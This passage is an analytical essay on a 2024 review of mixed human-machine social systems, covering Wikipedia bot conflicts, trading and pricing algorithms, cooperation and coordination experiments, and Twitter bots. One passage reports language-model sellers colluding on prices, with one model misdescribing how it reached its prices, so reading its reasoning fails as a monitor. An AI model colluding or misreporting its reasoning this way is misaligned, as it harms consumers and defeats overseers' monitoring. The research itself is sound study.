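# "A new sociology of humans and machines": the research agenda of Tsvetkova, Yasseri, Pescetelli and Werner

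## The paper and its central claim that machines are social actors

*A new sociology of humans and machines* is a review article by Milena Tsvetkova, Taha Yasseri, Niccolò Pescetelli and Tobias Werner, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2024. It examines what happens when many people and many automated programs act in the same market, website or road network. The authors hold that the people and programs form one social system, and that nobody can predict its behaviour by studying only the people or only the machines. They sort the evidence into five situations (competition, coordination, cooperation, contagion and collective decision-making) and describe four settings in more detail: high-frequency trading, Twitter, Wikipedia and the discussion site Reddit.

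When they wrote it, Tsvetkova worked in the Department of Methodology at the London School of Economics, Yasseri in the School of Sociology at University College Dublin, Pescetelli at the New Jersey Institute of Technology and Werner at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. They had posted a preprint in February 2024 under the title *Human-machine social systems*. The journal version has a new title and a revised abstract. "Autonomous machines" became "intelligent machines", "co-evolution" became "co-development", and the call for a new sociology was added to both the abstract and the title.

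The article is a narrative review. Tsvetkova and colleagues state that they did not search the literature systematically and chose examples to illustrate a way of thinking. The review can therefore show that an effect has occurred, but not how often it occurs or how many studies failed to find it. Some of the examples are the authors' own work, including the Wikipedia study discussed below.

### Forerunners

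The idea of a sociology that includes machines is about forty years old. In 1985 the British sociologist Steve Woolgar asked why his discipline studied the builders of artificial intelligence and the effects of their work, but not the machines themselves. The 2024 preprint does not cite him, but it does cite actor-network theory, the approach of Bruno Latour, John Law and others, in which anything that makes a difference to a course of events counts as an actor, whether it is a person or a door closer. It also draws on a research programme in psychology known as "computers are social actors". Clifford Nass and colleagues named the programme in 1994, with experiments in which people were polite to computers even though they knew they were dealing with machines. In 2017 Tsvetkova led a survey, across several disciplines, of what she and her co-authors called human-machine networks. Two years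 later, in the *Nature* article "Machine behaviour", Iyad Rahwan and colleagues proposed that scientists should observe and measure what algorithms do, much as biologists study animals.

Tsvetkova and colleagues (2024) share with actor-network theory the assumption that humans and machines belong to one system. They take from psychologists the finding that people respond socially to computers, and from Rahwan's group the practice of observing how machines behave. But they stress the "multiplicity, independence, and heterogeneity" of machines, whereas older work often treated "technology" as a single thing that acts on society. A stock market, for example, contains thousands of trading programs that have different owners and aims and respond to each other. Tsvetkova and colleagues also want to study groups and networks, while most experiments in the psychological tradition put one user in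 front of one device.

### What counts as a machine

By "machine" the authors mean a computational artefact, which they place on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | Software that exists only in digital space | Physical devices such as humanoid robots |
| Algorithmic sophistication | Fixed if-then rules | Generative models that learn from data |
| Autonomy | Fully managed by people | Fully autonomous |
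| Sociality | Background infrastructure | Something like a human peer |
| Multiplicity | One large model, such as GPT-4 | Many simple models |
| Heterogeneity | A bot farm whose accounts act in step | Trading algorithms with competing strategies |
| Generality | A program that only plays chess | An open-ended problem-solver such as a large language model |

The review covers only machines that are numerous, autonomous and social. Tsvetkova and colleagues call behaviour social if it influences other actors in the system, human or machine, and they in turn influence it. The definition does not require a machine to be conscious or morally responsible.

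The authors leave out recommender systems (the programs that choose what a user sees next), web crawlers, smart electricity grids, traffic lights and traffic that mixes human-driven and automated vehicles. They also leave out botnets, in which one operator runs many accounts together, and "cyborgs", meaning people assisted by bots or bots assisted by people. They say they exclude these systems because others have discussed them at length.

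Some of these exclusions are easy to defend. A crawler that indexes pages hardly interacts with anyone, and a botnet is closer to one actor with many accounts than to many actors. But botnets and cyborgs are hard to exclude in practice. Tsvetkova and her colleagues write that researchers struggle to tell autonomous bots on Twitter from managed accounts, hacked accounts, cyborgs and botnets, so the evidence on Twitter bots that they review probably includes some of what they meant to exclude.

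The omission of recommender systems is harder to justify. A recommender changes what people read and adapts to what they read, which is the two-way influence in the authors' definition. They also attribute part of the power of Twitter bots to the way these bots skew the platform's recommendations. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) later included recommender systems among the artificial agents that their field should study.

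### The argument, premise by premise

"A new sociology of humans and machines" starts from the claim that machines are social actors because they influence others and are themselves influenced. This is a modest claim, since a trading program that reacts to prices and moves them fits the definition. But some of the machines in the review do not. Several of the experiments on cooperation use bots that contribute every time, whatever the people around them do, so these bots influence others without being influenced. Either the definition is too narrow or these bots are closer to a fixed feature of the environment, and the paper does not address this.

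The paper's next premise is that machines behave differently from people. The preprint describes machines as more predictable and persistent, faster, more precise and often better informed, but also less adaptable and harder to influence. People work from local information, settle for what is good enough, make errors, learn and give in to peer pressure. The authors expected these differences to last for the near future and noted that few of the machines then active in human-machine systems used sophisticated machine learning. The premise is therefore strongest for simple scripts. A language model that writes fluent prose and adjusts to its partner differs from a person in other ways, which researchers have to establish anew.

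People treat machines like other people in some ways but not in others. In experiments in the "computers are social actors" tradition, people return a computer's favours and apply gender stereotypes to it. Other studies in the review find that, compared with how they treat humans, people feel less gratitude, anger and pride towards machines, act more selfishly with them and judge them more harshly when they make a mistake. But people still conform to robots and follow advice from algorithms, including some unethical advice. These findings are compatible, because a person can be polite to a machine and still feel free to exploit it.

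The last premise is that, in a social system, the result for the group can differ greatly from the sum or average of its members' characteristics. Mark Granovetter's 1978 model of crowds, which the paper cites, shows how. In a crowd of a hundred people, one will riot unprompted, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to ninety-nine, so everybody ends up rioting. If a machine that never joins replaces the person who needed one example, and the other ninety-nine people stay the same, only the first person riots, because nobody else sees enough people rioting to join.

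The authors conclude from these premises that researchers must study outcomes at the level of the system. Such outcomes can still be explained, since anyone who knew all the thresholds could predict the riot. But the observer needs to know how humans and machines behave and how each responds to the other, and studying only one of them cannot show that.

### Three orders of difference

Tsvetkova and colleagues distinguish three ways a group of humans and machines comes to differ from a group of only humans. An invented example illustrates them with numbers.

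Four players hold 10 coins each. Each puts some coins into a common pot, and the organiser doubles the pot and shares it equally. Each coin in the pot returns only half a coin to its giver, but it also gives half a coin to each of the others. This is a social dilemma because each player gains by giving nothing, while all are better off if everyone gives. Suppose four humans give 6 coins each. The pot of 24 doubles to 48 and each player receives 12, which makes 16 with the 4 coins they kept.

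A first-order difference arises because machines act differently from humans, even if nobody knows they are there. Suppose a covert bot, one that passes as human, replaces one player and gives all 10 of its coins, while the other three players still give 6 each. The pot is now 28 and doubles to 56. Each player receives 14, so the three humans end with 18 each.

Second-order differences arise because people act differently towards machines, and because machines also deal with each other. Suppose the three humans learn what the fourth player is and cut their gifts to 2. The pot falls to 16 and doubles to 32, each share is 8, and with the 8 coins they kept the humans are back at 16. Somebody who looked only at their earnings would conclude that the bot had made no difference, although they have cut their giving by two thirds. (With a single bot the example has no dealings between machines; a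 second bot would add them.)

A third-order difference appears when machines change how people treat each other. A human now replaces the bot, but the other players keep giving 2 and the newcomer adopts the habit. The pot of 8 doubles to 16, and each player receives 4. All four end with 12, a quarter less than the original four humans did, even though the game no longer includes a machine.

The numbers are chosen to make the effect harmful, but it can also be beneficial. In experimental markets described in the preprint, the presence of trading algorithms led people to trade more rationally, which reduced price bubbles. Third-order effects are the most distinctive part of the scheme and the hardest to demonstrate, because the researcher has to follow people after the machine has gone. Yasseri and colleagues cite one experiment that did this, in which automated steering made pairs of human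 drivers less willing to give way to each other, even after the experimenters had switched it off. They also warn against reading too much into such results, because a habit that outlasts one encounter is a carry-over, which becomes a social norm only if people come to expect it of each other and reinforce it.

### A test case: Wikipedia's bots

Wikipedia is a good place to test the idea that machines form a society of their own, because its bots have named accounts and the site records every edit. The bots fix links, correct spelling and remove vandalism. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016, published in *PLoS ONE* in 2017), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes, Yasseri and colleagues used these records to study whether bots disagree. They took the edits from 13 language editions over Wikipedia's first ten years, 2001 to 2010, and identified 1,549 bots. They measured disagreement by reverts, which are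 edits that undo someone else's by restoring an earlier version of the page.

On the English Wikipedia, bots averaged 105 reverts with other bots over the decade, while human editors averaged 3 with other humans. The bot average was 24 on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese. In 46 per cent of the English bot pairs with any reverts, each bot had reverted the other at least once, compared with 9 per cent of human pairs. The typical gap between bot reverts was about a month, and some exchanges went on for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that helpful bots "may end up in continuous disagreement", and blamed the lack of a formal way for the bots' owners to coordinate.

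Several cautions in the study weaken the headline. Bots make far more edits than people do, and only about 0.2 per cent of bot edits on the English edition reverted another bot, while the comparable figure for people was about 8 per cent. Most of the apparent disagreement was between bots that maintained links between language editions. The authors believed this disagreement had ended by the time they published, because many editions began taking these links from a central database, Wikidata, in 2013.

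Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, disputed how the data had been interpreted. Both had edited Wikipedia for more than ten years, and Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs it, so they knew the site well but were hardly neutral about its reputation. They built a new dataset of 561,936 cases in which one bot reverted another on article pages, covering seven language editions up to the end of 2016. To find out what the bots had been doing, they read individual cases closely, found phrases in the bots' edit summaries that identified each type of work, sorted the whole dataset by these phrases and checked random samples by hand.

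Two routine tasks, maintaining links between language editions and repairing "double redirects", accounted for 95.8 per cent of the reverts. A double redirect arises when an editor renames an article and an old title ends up pointing to another old title. Xqbot and DarknessBot, two bots the press had presented as enemies, had both repaired the redirect for the article on relations between Japan and the United States. Human editors had added spaces around the dash in the title and removed them seven months later. Each bot updated the redirect after one of these changes, and the second update happened to restore the earlier text. Both bots ran the same code for the same purpose. Geiger and Halfaker's best estimate was that about 0.5 per cent of the reverts were real conflicts between bots, and their most cautious estimate was at most 4 per cent.

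The two studies seem to contradict each other on how often bots answer a revert, since Geiger and Halfaker found that 93.9 per cent of reverts went unanswered. Much of the difference comes from what each team counted. The earlier study followed each pair of bots across all articles, so it counted a pair as reciprocating even if one bot updated the other's link on one page and the other did the same on a different page. Geiger and Halfaker counted an answer only if it came on the same page, which is a better measure of whether two bots are fighting over an article.

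Real conflicts between bots did occur. In July 2016 a bug made the bot CyberBot II delete parts of references that it was supposed to repair. AnomieBOT restored them, CyberBot II deleted them again, and on one article they made 41 reverts in four days. In another case an administrator entered a category's new name for one bot but forgot to update the page that guided a second bot, and the two moved the same articles back and forth until a developer noticed. Nobody had designed these loops, and neither bot would have produced one alone. They are small examples of what Tsvetkova et al. (2024) mean by an outcome of the system. They are also rare, and in every conflict that Geiger and Halfaker examined, Wikipedia's editors had already found and fixed the problem.

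In the 2024 preprint, Tsvetkova and colleagues accept most of this correction. They write that reverts between bots rarely reflect a direct conflict of opinion, and are either routine maintenance or a reflection of conflicts between the bots' owners. Yasseri and colleagues are less careful in the 2026 chapter, where they again use the Wikipedia bots to illustrate "persistent conflicts" between software agents without the qualification.

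The dispute also raises the question of what the actor is. Geiger and Halfaker treat a bot and its developer as a single unit. On the English Wikipedia, a committee approves each bot for a defined task, and the developer must answer complaints or risk losing the approval. When a bot "learns" to avoid a conflict, usually a person has rewritten it. The 2024 preprint cites a 2015 study by Maxime Clément and Matthieu Guitton, in which editors who objected to policing bots mostly attacked the legitimacy of the rule being enforced, not the penalty, and infers that editors also regard bots as extensions of their owners. This is awkward for a paper about autonomous machines, because the people involved in the best-documented site it discusses do not seem to think the machines are autonomous.

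### Whether a machine can have agency

Timaite and Castelle make a more general form of this objection in *Agents without Agency*, a paper for a 2025 conference on AI, ethics and society. They do not discuss the 2024 article, but their argument applies to it. They argue that computer scientists treat agency as a property that a system has to some degree, whereas sociologists and anthropologists treat it, with good reason, as a status that people give or refuse each other. They borrow a two-part definition of agency from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman. Flexibility is the capacity to control and plan behaviour and to anticipate how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame the agent, grant it rights and hold it to duties. They applied this definition to six influential accounts of software agents from the 1990s and found that all six included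 some flexibility, but only one included any element of accountability.

They also have a political worry that if the public comes to believe a program acts on its own, the company that sells it can shift the blame for harm onto the program. They suggest asking users whether they would blame an AI agent for a failure, accept its account of itself, or give it a gift and expect one in return. If the answer is no, they do not consider it an agent in the full sense.

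The 2024 article is partly open to this criticism. Its scale from "fully managed to fully autonomous" treats autonomy as a quantity inside the machine, an assumption that Timaite and Castelle reject. Its definition of social behaviour is less vulnerable because it requires only that influence run both ways, without reference to duties or intentions.

Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner give a fuller reply, though they do not present it as one. They distinguish the machine's observable behaviour from the intentions people read into it and from the organisational rules that steer how people respond. They call a machine cooperative when its actions support a joint result, and they state that this implies no human-like motive. They place responsibility with the people and organisations that set up and run the system. In one of their examples, a program recommends how to divide work among staff. In one office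 a manager decides whether to follow the recommendation, while in another it becomes the default and employees must justify any departure from it. The same program has far more influence in the second office because the organisation has given its output authority.

This reply concedes most of what Timaite and Castelle want on responsibility but keeps what the 2024 argument depends on. A first-order difference requires only that the machine behaves differently, whatever people think of it. Second-order differences depend on what people take the machine to be, so an account of how people attribute agency would strengthen that part of the scheme.

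The choice of unit of analysis remains open and may have to vary with the setting. On Wikipedia, a researcher can look up who runs a bot, read the committee's discussion of it, and study the bot and its developer together. Covert bots on Twitter have no declared owner, and a researcher can often observe only the account's behaviour.

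## Competition, coordination and cooperation between people and machines

In all three situations, each actor's best choice depends on what the others choose. Economists study such situations as games, and Tsvetkova and colleagues use the standard games to distinguish the three.

In competition, the actors want something they cannot share, such as a customer or a contract. The purest model is the zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, but auctions and markets with a few rival sellers are also competitive. In coordination, the actors largely want the same thing but have difficulty making their choices fit together. Drivers, for example, hardly care which side of the road they use, as long as everyone uses the same one. Cooperation concerns social dilemmas such as the common pot described earlier, which economists call a public goods game. The prisoner's dilemma is the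 same problem for two players, each of whom either cooperates or defects.

Many real cases fit more than one of these descriptions. The 2024 preprint lists Wikipedia's editors under both coordination and cooperation. Two petrol stations compete for drivers, but they also face a prisoner's dilemma, because each gains by undercutting the other and both earn more if neither does. If they cooperate, drivers pay higher prices.

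### High-frequency trading and the flash crash

High-frequency trading programs buy and sell large volumes at great speed. They generally act as market makers, which means they keep offering to buy and sell, so other traders can deal quickly and cheaply. They also tend to exploit pricing errors before these disappear. If a share worth 100 slips to 99 for no good reason, a program that buys it earns the difference and helps push the price back up. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite several studies in which such programs reduced short-term volatility, although other studies link them to higher volatility over longer periods.

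Trading programs can destabilize a market because most of them react to the same public information in similar ways, so their trades resemble each other more than human trades do. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Tsvetkova and colleagues, citing a 2017 study by Andrei Kirilenko and others, write that the algorithms did not cause the crash but made it worse by amplifying the volatility. Programs that buy during a small dip steady the price. But even when no program malfunctions, a larger fall can make many of them sell or stop trading at once, which leaves fewer buyers, pushes the price down further and triggers more selling.

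Human traders also react to the programs. In one online cryptocurrency market that the preprint describes, people followed a bot's purchases with their own, which increased buying volumes. On auction sites, newcomers who lost to "sniping" programs, which bid at the last moment, were less likely to come back. The snipers' owners gained little or nothing, so the programs probably left the marketplace worse off.

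### How pricing algorithms learn to charge more

Economists compare prices with the Nash equilibrium, at which no seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) uses the term "algorithmic collusion" when learning algorithms reach prices above that level. The term does not imply an agreement or intent. Much of the research uses a simple method called Q-learning, which can produce high prices.

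Two shops choose a high or a low price every day. If both choose high, each earns 10, and if both choose low, each earns 4. If only one chooses low, it earns 13 and the other earns 1. Each shop's program keeps a table with a number for every combination of yesterday's two prices and its own possible price today. The number estimates the profit that will follow from that choice, with later profits counting for less. The program usually picks the price with the highest number and sometimes tries a random one. It then corrects the number it used:

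new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (today's profit + δ × best estimate for tomorrow)

Here α sets how fast the program learns and δ sets how heavily it weights future rewards. The formula does not include the rival's aims, but the table's entries depend on yesterday's prices, so they can capture how the rival tends to respond.

Suppose that, after much trial and error, both programs keep their price after earning 10 or 13 and switch after earning 4 or 1, a rule known as win-stay-lose-shift. If one shop now undercuts the other, it earns 13 that day and the other earns 1. The other then switches to the low price, so both earn 4 on the second day, and both return to the high price on the third. With δ at 0.9, charging the high price for ever is worth 100, while undercutting once is worth 13 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 100, or 97.6. The estimated value of the high price is therefore higher, and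 the day of low profits punishes undercutting even though nobody programmed a punishment.

In simulations published in 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that Q-learning algorithms can learn to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Werner, a co-author of the 2024 article, worked with Kasberger, Martin and Normann on a 2026 study of the strategies such algorithms use in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Anwar and Georgalos (2026) report in *Playing Against the Machine* that the algorithms that kept the same partner rarely used "grim trigger", which answers one defection by never cooperating again. They relied on win-stay-lose-shift and on a cycling strategy that people hardly ever use. High prices can also arise because a program that stops experimenting too soon may never discover that undercutting is profitable, and someone who sees only the prices cannot tell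 whether the programs are cooperating or have failed to learn.

Whether algorithms collude more than people depends on the market. In earlier experiments by Werner, Q-learning algorithms were often more collusive than humans in small markets. Hans-Theo Normann and Martin Sternberg found that markets with both human and algorithmic sellers were more collusive than markets with only human sellers. But in the 2026 study, the algorithms cooperated less than people when cooperation was risky. Tsvetkova and colleagues also cite field studies in support of the experiments, including a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and others and two studies of online retail. Such studies are better evidence that prices rise than of how the programs raise them.

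Language models have made the problem harder to define. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models divided several product markets among themselves without exchanging messages. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested whether a regulator could catch collusion by reading the models' explanations of their decisions. They studied nine models in simulated markets with two or three sellers, and measured separately whether a model's stated reasoning matched the structure of its actual decisions and whether it reported its intentions accurately. The most collusive model accurately reported its intention to cooperate but misdescribed how it reached its prices. The model whose stated reasoning best matched the structure of its decisions still kept prices above the Nash level in both two-seller and three-seller markets. Lee and Park conclude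 that monitoring a model's reasoning cannot be the only safeguard against collusion.

### Coordination and the value of a little noise

The preprint's best example of a helpful machine comes from Shirado and Christakis's *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (2017). They placed 4,000 online participants in 230 networks of 20 positions. Each player chose green, orange or purple, could change colour at any time, and saw only the colours of their direct neighbours. The group had five minutes to reach a state where no two connected players had the same colour, and everyone earned more the sooner this happened.

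A group could get stuck even if everybody played sensibly. Each player might already have the colour that clashed least with the neighbours, and a clash could still remain that nobody could remove alone. Somebody first had to make a move that seemed bad before the group could resolve it. The economist Simon Gächter compared this with the stag hunt, a standard game in which hunters must work together to catch a stag but each is tempted to hunt a rabbit alone.

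In most of the networks, bots took three of the 20 positions without the players' knowledge. The bots picked a colour at random in 0, 10 or 30 per cent of their decisions and otherwise chose the least common colour among their neighbours. Shirado and Christakis put them in the best-connected, least-connected or random positions, which made nine combinations of randomness and placement.

Groups of humans alone solved the puzzle in 20 of 30 sessions, with a median time of 232.4 seconds. Groups with centrally placed bots that had 10 per cent noise solved it in 17 of 20 sessions, with a median of 103.1 seconds. These bots also changed how people played with each other, shortening clashes that nobody could resolve alone, even between humans with no bot as a neighbour. Bots without noise reduced the number of clashes but prolonged the stuck ones, while bots with 30 per cent noise did the opposite.

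This was the only one of the nine combinations that differed significantly from humans alone. In seven of the other eight, a smaller share of groups succeeded than without bots, according to the study's supplementary information, but none of these differences was significant. Groups with very noisy bots at the edge of the network had an even lower median time, 70.6 seconds, but 6 of the 20 failed. The statistical support for the winning combination is moderate. Its p-value was 0.015, while a strict correction for nine comparisons would require about 0.006. When Shirado and Christakis adjusted for the difficulty of each network, the p-value fell to 0.005, which meets that threshold.

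The preprint contrasts this success with *Human-agent coordination in a group formation game* by Takko, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2021). Thirty players in three colours swapped places on a network, trying to gather each colour into one cluster. The bots followed a model of how people had played an earlier version. Groups of only humans reached the maximum score in all four of their games. Mixed groups of 15 humans and 15 bots played nine games and did not reach it within the 15 rounds. They also did worse than simulated groups of only bots.

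The preprint explains the result by saying that bots trained on human behaviour process information less efficiently and adapt more slowly. Takko and colleagues suggest this as one possibility, but their experiment cannot establish it. They fitted the bots to people who were rewarded only for the progress of all three colours, whereas the new players earned most of their points from their own colour's cluster. The bots kept breaking up clusters that were already worth points to the humans. All the human games also came first, so the order of play could have affected the result. With 13 games and 30 volunteers, the experiment shows that copying people's behaviour from one set of incentives into another can go badly, but not that human-like bots are poor partners in general.

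The bots in the colouring game were not very different from people either. They acted every 1.5 seconds, which Shirado and Christakis chose as a typical human reaction time. People playing without bots made locally bad moves about 4 per cent of the time, and groups did best when their central members made such moves occasionally. A bot that picks a colour at random in 10 per cent of its decisions will pick its existing colour in a third of those cases, so its random picks change its colour in at most about 7 per cent of decisions. The bots that never made a random move were the least like people, and they did not help.

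### Cooperation and the machine penalty

Experiments on cooperation have to separate what a machine does from what people believe it to be. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a human or a bot. To separate the two, they told about half of each group the truth about their partner and the rest the opposite. The bot used a learning algorithm that rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished prolonged defection.

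People cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with bots and 41 per cent with humans, mainly because cooperation between humans declined over time while the bots kept it steady. But people cooperated about ten percentage points less when their partner was labelled a bot. The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, whatever the partner had done before, and the gap lasted through all 50 rounds. Bots that were correctly labelled lost their whole advantage over humans. The researchers told another 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this had no effect.

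Researchers now call this reluctance the machine penalty. Distrust does not seem to be the main cause. Anwar and Georgalos describe a 2021 study by Jurgis Karpus and others in which people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human, yet cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Yasseri and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine to cooperate without feeling equally obliged to reciprocate.

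The preprint's main evidence that a few hidden bots can raise cooperation in larger groups is *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011). The experiments used networks of 24 players, each with five neighbours. In each of ten rounds, players received 10 points and decided how many to contribute. Each contributed point returned 0.4 points to the contributor and to each neighbour. In some games, four of the players were computer-controlled and always contributed everything or always contributed nothing.

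When every human had one fully contributing bot neighbour, or nearly so, average contributions rose, but they fell when that bot gave nothing. People with two fully contributing bot neighbours gave more than people with none but less than people with one, apparently because they could free-ride on so much generosity. The preprint reports this result correctly and rightly concludes that such bots should be spread out.

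It leaves out the limits of the effect. Suri and Watts found no sign that generosity spread beyond direct neighbours, and people two steps from the artificial players gave slightly less than people in the same positions in all-human games. The gains were also modest, since for each extra point the artificial players gave, the 20 humans together gave 0.8 to 1.4 extra points, depending on the network. And because the harmful players were as influential as the helpful ones, the experiment is just as much evidence that a few hidden bots can damage cooperation.

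Suri and Watts did not tell participants about the artificial players and did not believe a general notice would have changed the results. Other experiments make this doubtful. In one cited by Tsvetkova and colleagues, people knew that some players were artificial but not which ones, and cooperation rose slightly among the bots' direct neighbours but not significantly in the network as a whole. In another, groups with identifiable bots did no better than all-human groups.

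Hidden bots do not always raise cooperation either. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* reports a 2020 experiment by Shirado and Christakis with 1,024 people. Hidden, well-dispersed bots failed to raise cooperation, whether they always cooperated or reciprocated what they received. But when bots suggested that people form links with cooperators and break links with defectors, cooperation rose from 60.4 per cent at the start to 79.4 per cent at the end. A single such bot could be enough, and the method also worked when people knew it was a bot.

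### Talking to the machine

In most of these experiments, players could not talk to each other. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, let players send short messages chosen from a fixed list, which doubled mutual cooperation both between two people and between a person and the study's algorithm. But players could not see whether their partner was a person or a machine, so the experiment could not show whether talk overcomes people's tendency to cooperate less when they know their partner is a machine.

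Anwar and Georgalos tested this in a laboratory with 234 people, who played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against either OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 or another participant. The game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing after each round. Without chat, people cooperated with the model in 49 per cent of rounds. This rose to 84 per cent with one free chat before each game and 85 per cent with a chat before every round. When they could chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points less with a human than with the model. This difference was of borderline significance and was no longer detectable in the last three games.

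So the penalty disappeared even though nobody hid the machine's identity. However, the experiment had no group in which two people played without talking, so it is unclear whether conversation removed a penalty or these participants would never have imposed one. Three other studies from 2025, which Anwar and Georgalos cite, still found that people cooperated less when they knew they were facing an AI.

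The participants also played differently against humans and the model. The most common strategy against a human was tit-for-tat, copying the partner's last move, which 40 per cent of players used. Unconditional cooperation was the most common strategy against the model, used by 40 per cent of players, compared with 15 per cent against a human. The model opened by cooperating in at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first, which may explain why a single conversation was enough. If so, people were relying on predictable behaviour that another owner could change, and many would be unprepared for a model designed to cooperate only as long as that was profitable.

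### Whether bots help most by being unlike people

Tsvetkova and colleagues conclude that machines are often more useful when they are "superhuman or simply 'alien'" than when they imitate people. The experiments support a narrower claim, that machines help when they supply something that people in that situation do not, such as an occasional bad move in a stuck network, steady cooperation when human partners lose patience, or a better choice of partners. Whether the behaviour is human-like matters less. The greedy bots in the colouring game were more mechanical than the noisy ones and less useful, while GPT-5.2 combined very regular play with the human ability to converse. Supporting the broader claim would require comparing a human-like bot with an alien one on the same task while holding everything else constant, which none of these experiments did.

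For bots that simply cooperate, the generalisation also fails to separate how they behave from whether they appear human. In the 2019 prisoner's dilemma, the most successful partner had an advantage because it behaved more steadily than a person and also passed as one. The preprint specifies "covert" bots when it summarises the evidence on cooperation, but its discussion calls them more problematic than bots that declare themselves. Keeping the benefit while disclosing the bots would require designs that work without passing as human.

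Such designs include the partner-suggesting bots and the talking model. The noisy bots in the colouring game also seem to have kept at least part of their effect. When Shirado and Christakis labelled them as bots in a further test with 340 people, groups took 153.4 seconds, compared with 103.1 when the bots were not labelled. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 20 networks the test could easily have missed a real loss of effect.

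Where the benefit does require concealment, it is hard to obtain legitimately. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that a bot cannot ask its partner for permission to pass as human, because asking would reveal that it is a bot, so people would have to agree in advance to a general policy of deception. Such a policy might also defeat itself, because if hidden bots became common enough for everyone to suspect them, the penalty could fall on people as well. In their experiment, about half of the people who thought they were playing a bot were playing a human.

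## Contagion and collective decision-making in mixed groups

Tsvetkova and colleagues distinguish contagion and collective decision-making from competition, coordination and cooperation because in the first two, people mainly use each other as sources of information. People repeat a rumour or take up a new slang word because they are unsure what is true or proper and look to others to find out, or because they want to fit in.

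Contagion is the spread of information, opinions, emotions or behaviour through a network. In collective decision-making, a group makes a choice or solves a problem by combining its members' opinions, for instance by averaging estimates or counting votes. The two overlap when members see earlier answers before giving their own. If the tenth person to guess the number of sweets in a jar has read the first nine guesses, the tenth guess is partly copied, so the group has less information than it would from ten independent guesses.

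### How a weak bot could move a population

Tsvetkova and colleagues argue that bots can shift a whole population even though they barely influence anyone they contact directly. They can do this by being numerous, persistent and well placed in a network. One proposed mechanism is the "spiral of silence" from communication research, in which people who think they are in the minority keep quiet, which makes their side look smaller and silences more of them.

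Suppose 50 people in an online forum support a new road and 50 oppose it, and all of them post. Three bots then start posting in support, so opponents are now 50 of 103 posters, or 48.5 per cent. Five opponents post only if their side makes up at least 49 per cent of posters, so they stop. That leaves 45 of 98, or 45.9 per cent. Ten others need at least 46 per cent, so they stop too, and the opponents' share falls below 40 per cent even though nobody has changed their mind about the road.

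A simulation of this process, which Tsvetkova and colleagues cite, found that bots making up 2 to 4 per cent of a highly polarised network could tip the climate of opinion in two out of three cases. The result depended on where the bots were in the network and how densely it was connected.

Keijzer and Mäs (2021), in *The strength of weak bots*, simulated a different mechanism, in which people do change their beliefs. Each simulated person holds several beliefs and occasionally sends one to a neighbour who disagrees with it. The neighbour adopts it with a probability equal to the share of beliefs the two have in common, so friends who agree on four beliefs out of five persuade each other on the fifth 80 per cent of the time. A very active bot converts its contacts so quickly that they can end up with little in common with their friends. If a contact and a friend agree on only one belief in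 five, the chance of passing anything on drops to 20 per cent. A less active bot changes its contacts slowly enough that they can still persuade their friends. In these simulations the most active bots also ended up with fewer converts among their direct contacts, because people tended to drop the bot's beliefs when their friends did not share them.

These models support the idea that weak influence can travel far, but their results differ on what else matters. Keijzer and Mäs conclude that the number of bots and messages may be less important than it seems. According to the preprint, bots have more influence when they are connected to central people, whereas in the model in *Information Pollution by Social Bots* (2019), they did more damage by targeting random users than by targeting the best-connected ones. A simulation can show that a mechanism would work under certain rules of behaviour,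 but finding out whether people on a real platform follow those rules requires observation.

### Twitter and the Catalan referendum

Most of the observations come from Twitter, now called X. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite papers from 2012 and 2017 estimating that 9 to 15 per cent of its users were bots. They also report that 76 per cent of interactions were between humans, 19 per cent went from bots to humans, 3 per cent from humans to bots and 2 per cent between bots. These interaction figures come from a study of a single event, the Catalan independence referendum of 1 October 2017, though the paper presents them as a description of Twitter.

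For *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems*, Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico (2018) collected about 3.6 million tweets from the days around the vote. Their software labelled nearly a third of the users as bots, and these accounts produced 23.6 per cent of the posts. In a core network of about 12,000 users with stronger ties, humans were on average 1.8 times as central as bots, but the bots mostly directed their activity at the best-connected humans. In messages to supporters of independence, the bots associated freedom and independence with fighting, police violence and shame on the Spanish government.

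The bots' messages in each camp matched the tone that people in that camp used with each other, so the bots seem to have amplified an existing mood more than they created one. The study measured only what people were exposed to, not whether anyone became angrier or changed their mind as a result.

De Domenico later returned to the referendum with González-Bailón and reached a less alarming conclusion. *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events* (González-Bailón and De Domenico, 2021) separated unverified bots from accounts that behaved like bots but were verified by Twitter, such as those of news organisations and journalists. The verified accounts were less than 1 per cent of the total, yet users retweeted them far more often than the others. Unverified bots were only slightly more central than human accounts. The pattern was the same in the French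 Yellow Vest protests of 2018. González-Bailón said that further studies would have to test whether bots matter more when they hijack hashtags or game the ranking of content (Annenberg School for Communication, *Twitter Bots May Not Be as Influential as You Think*).

### Who is a bot, and who spreads false news

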